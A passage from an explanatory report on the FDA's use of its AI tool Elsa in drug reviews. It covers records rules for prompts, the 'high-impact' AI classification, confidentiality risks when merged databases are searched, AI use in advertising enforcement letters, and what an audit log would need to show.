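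Suppose the medical reviewer asks Elsa about the liver data and never uses the answer. The exchange is probably not a record, and the FDA may delete it. If the reviewer saves Elsa's table and uses it in the written review, the table probably is a record. But the FDA might classify it as "intermediary", meaning material used to create a later record, which the agency may destroy once the later record exists. Records needed for less than 180 days and not required for legal or financial obligations are "transitory", and the FDA may destroy them when it no longer needs them. A standard review of a novel drug takes about a year, so the agency could lawfully delete a prompt from the second month before it makes its decision.

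The FDA could choose to keep more, because the memo leaves the classification to each agency. The memo suggests that staff who use AI to search for requested documents might have to save their prompts, in case they later need to describe the search under oath. It doesn't cover the separate duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. Elsa stores users' prompts, but under the memo a log isn't a federal record merely because it exists inside an AI system.

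### The "high-impact" label

Federal policy requires testing and oversight for some AI tools before anyone sues. The rules come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For these uses, agencies have to:

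- test the system before deployment and assess its likely impact;
- monitor how it performs and whether it causes harm;
- train the people who use it;
- give people affected by a decision timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal.

HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) set a deadline of 3 April 2026, after which HHS agencies would stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply. The department's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

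The deadline had little effect on the FDA. HHS classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out*. Neither was in operation yet, and both belonged to other parts of the department, so none of the FDA's review tools had the label. HHS presumed another 13 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. FedScoop does not report whether Elsa was among them. By comparison, the Department of Veterans Affairs classified 59 percent of its listed uses as high-impact, although its inspectors found that it had left out the chatbots clinicians use.

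HHS can argue that Elsa only prepares material, and that reviewers and a signing official make the decision. A company whose drug the FDA rejects can already ask for a hearing. But the definition refers to *a* principal basis, so a decision can have several. If a reviewer accepts Elsa's summary of the liver findings and the approval depends on those findings, the summary could reasonably count as a principal basis. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that HHS might be reading the phrase opportunistically to avoid the safeguards, and complained that its published justifications are only two sentences long. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions. The inventory was online by late January 2026, according to HHS, so the classification predates Elsa's connection to the merged databases. That connection is a good reason for the department to reconsider the classification.

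EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for its decisions, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies access to their own files, subject to confidentiality. A company can ask EMA's committee to re-examine a negative opinion and later challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court. The EU AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for a list of high-risk uses, which does not include the assessment of medicines. EMA's principles do not require assessors to mark passages written by an LLM, so a company could read its whole file without being able to tell which passages an LLM wrote.

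### One company's data in another company's review

A drug application contains manufacturing methods, unpublished trial results and other trade secrets, which FDA employees are not allowed to reveal to competitors. The law also limits when one company's studies can support another company's product. Without such limits, a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials and a rival could use the results to win approval. The most important exception is for generic drugs, which can rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective.

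Lawyers differ on how strictly the FDA must keep sponsors' applications separate. Skadden says the agency may not look at one sponsor's application to inform its review of another's, while Hogan Lovells' *FDA launches “Elsa” AI tool to aid drug approvals* says only that there are "limits" to its authority to do so. The second view seems closer to practice. Reviewers can't forget the diabetes drugs they have already assessed when they review a new one. The FDA has also sometimes pooled trials from different companies, deliberately and with the companies' knowledge, to study a shared danger, as it did before its 2004 warning about antidepressants and suicidal thoughts in young people.

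A search across merged data could improperly bring one company's unpublished results into the review of another company's drug without anyone intending it. In a hypothetical case, a company applies for approval of a diabetes tablet, withdraws the application when several patients develop liver injuries after six months, and never publishes the results. A reviewer of a rival's similar tablet later asks Elsa how long a trial should last to detect liver problems in this class of drug. The search finds the first company's file, and Elsa recommends at least nine months because injuries tend to appear after six. The reviewer assumes that this comes from published studies and asks the rival for a longer trial.

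The answer doesn't name a company or quote a document, but it still reveals what the rival learned from its failure. The sponsor can't properly dispute the request because it can't see the evidence behind it. Patients might still benefit. If so, the FDA could do a pooled analysis openly, after lawyers decide what it may use and disclose.

The FDA's usual assurance is that its models do not train on data from industry. That prevents a secret from becoming a permanent part of the model, but in the example the rival's data reaches the model through a search rather than through training. Skadden warns that some of the old separation existed only because the FDA's systems were hard to use together. Officials say the new connections leave an audit trail. Examining the trail could expose the breach, but the rival has no reason to ask anyone to do so.

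A stricter design would let Elsa search only the application under review, public documents and any files the sponsor has the right to use. Opening anything else would require a recorded reason. The agency could test the barrier by planting fictitious applications, each containing an invented fact found nowhere else, and then asking questions about other drugs. If none of the facts appeared in 200 answers, the leak rate for questions of that kind would probably be below 1.5 percent:

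3 / 200 = 0.015

That is the usual approximation for an upper limit at 95 percent confidence. That limit would still allow up to 150 leaks in every 10,000 such questions, so the agency would need a much larger test.

Confidentiality also depends on how the FDA answers requests for records. According to Skadden, staff use Elsa to help determine whether a sponsor has publicly acknowledged that an application exists. The FDA generally keeps the existence of an unapproved application secret unless the sponsor has disclosed it. If Elsa wrongly matched a company's announcement about one drug to another drug in its pipeline, the agency's reply could reveal the second drug's application to competitors before the agency released any records.

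### Letters about drug advertising

Companies send the FDA their prescription drug advertisements with Form 2253. If the agency finds an advertisement misleading, it can send an untitled letter or, for more serious violations, a warning letter that threatens further action.

FDA officials had said publicly that the agency did not use AI for enforcement or external communications. At the Food and Drug Law Institute's conference in May 2026, officials acknowledged using it "in connection with" both kinds of letter when they concern promotion. This account comes from Skadden, which does not quote or date the earlier denials, so the practice may have changed after they were made.

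"In connection with" could mean that AI scanned thousands of advertisements for suspicious claims, compared a claim with the label, or drafted the letter. If AI only picks out advertisements and a lawyer then reads them and writes the letter, the accusation at least reflects a person's reasoning, but the selection could still be unfair. Tiffany Branch, an official in the commissioner's office, confirmed at the conference that AI has its own bias in this work, as human reviewers do. A company that received a letter would not know how many similar advertisements the software had passed over.

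Companies also have little chance of getting an answer from a court. The appeals court in Washington held in 2012 that an FDA warning letter is not a final action, so a company usually can't sue over one and never receives an administrative record. It can reply to the agency and point out mistakes, but the FDA publishes the letter, which can hurt the company's reputation even if the reasoning is wrong.

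### What outsiders can find out today

For newly approved drugs, the FDA publishes many staff reviews, with confidential information blacked out. Since July 2025 it has also published batches of complete response letters. These documents show what the agency concluded and much of the evidence it cited, but the FDA is not required to identify passages drafted by AI. The National Archives memo applies the same filing rules to AI-written reports as to any other report and calls the use of AI "secondary".

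The sponsor is best placed to spot a factual error because it has the full application. If a complete response letter counted four cases of liver injury instead of three, the company could ask which patients the reviewer had included, but it couldn't tell from the letter whether Elsa or the reviewer had miscounted. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises companies to note any decline in the accuracy of the FDA's communications and to prepare data to contest AI-generated findings.

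To find out what part AI played in a decision, patients usually have only the published reviews and the Freedom of Information Act. A patient could request the prompts reviewers used on the tablet, but the FDA might withhold them as deliberative or confidential. A broader request, such as one for a list of every approval in which Elsa changed a conclusion, would probably fail because no such list exists. In *Gelb v. Department of Defense*, a federal court ruled in January 2025 that an agency did not have to write a program to combine information from several databases into a new record. The ruling was under appeal when the American Society of Access Professionals summarised it in its *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (2026).

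A court has more power because it can order an agency to complete the record, but someone has to bring a case first. Plaintiffs must show that the decision harmed them, and they usually need some sign that the agency used AI before they can get records of that use.

### What a log would have to contain

A saved conversation would show what the reviewer asked and what Elsa answered. It would not show that Elsa changed the reviewer's mind, or what the search had missed. For the liver question, a useful log would need at least these entries:

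| Entry | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's view before using Elsa | Whether the reviewer already thought the tablet was safe |
| The prompt, model version and settings | Whether someone else could repeat the request |
| The sources searched and the passages returned | Whether the third patient's laboratory values reached the model |
| The full answer | Whether the summary mentioned that patient |
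| The documents the reviewer opened and the text they changed | Whether the reviewer checked the answer |
| The conclusions of the reviewer, supervisor and signing official | Whether the omission survived to the decision |

Even a complete log shows only the order of events. A call with the sponsor that same afternoon might have made the reviewer less worried about the liver. To test Elsa's effect, the agency could give the original summary to ten other reviewers and a corrected one to another ten. If eight of the first group and three of the second recommended approval, the omission probably mattered, although chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time.

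Such a log would take time to keep, and reviewers might hesitate to record a tentative opinion that a company's lawyers could later quote against the agency. The FDA could limit the log to the most important questions and file it with the review, so that staff don't delete it as an intermediary record. The agency would also need to keep access to the model version that gave the answer, perhaps through its contract with the supplier, because a newer version might find the third patient and hide the original mistake.
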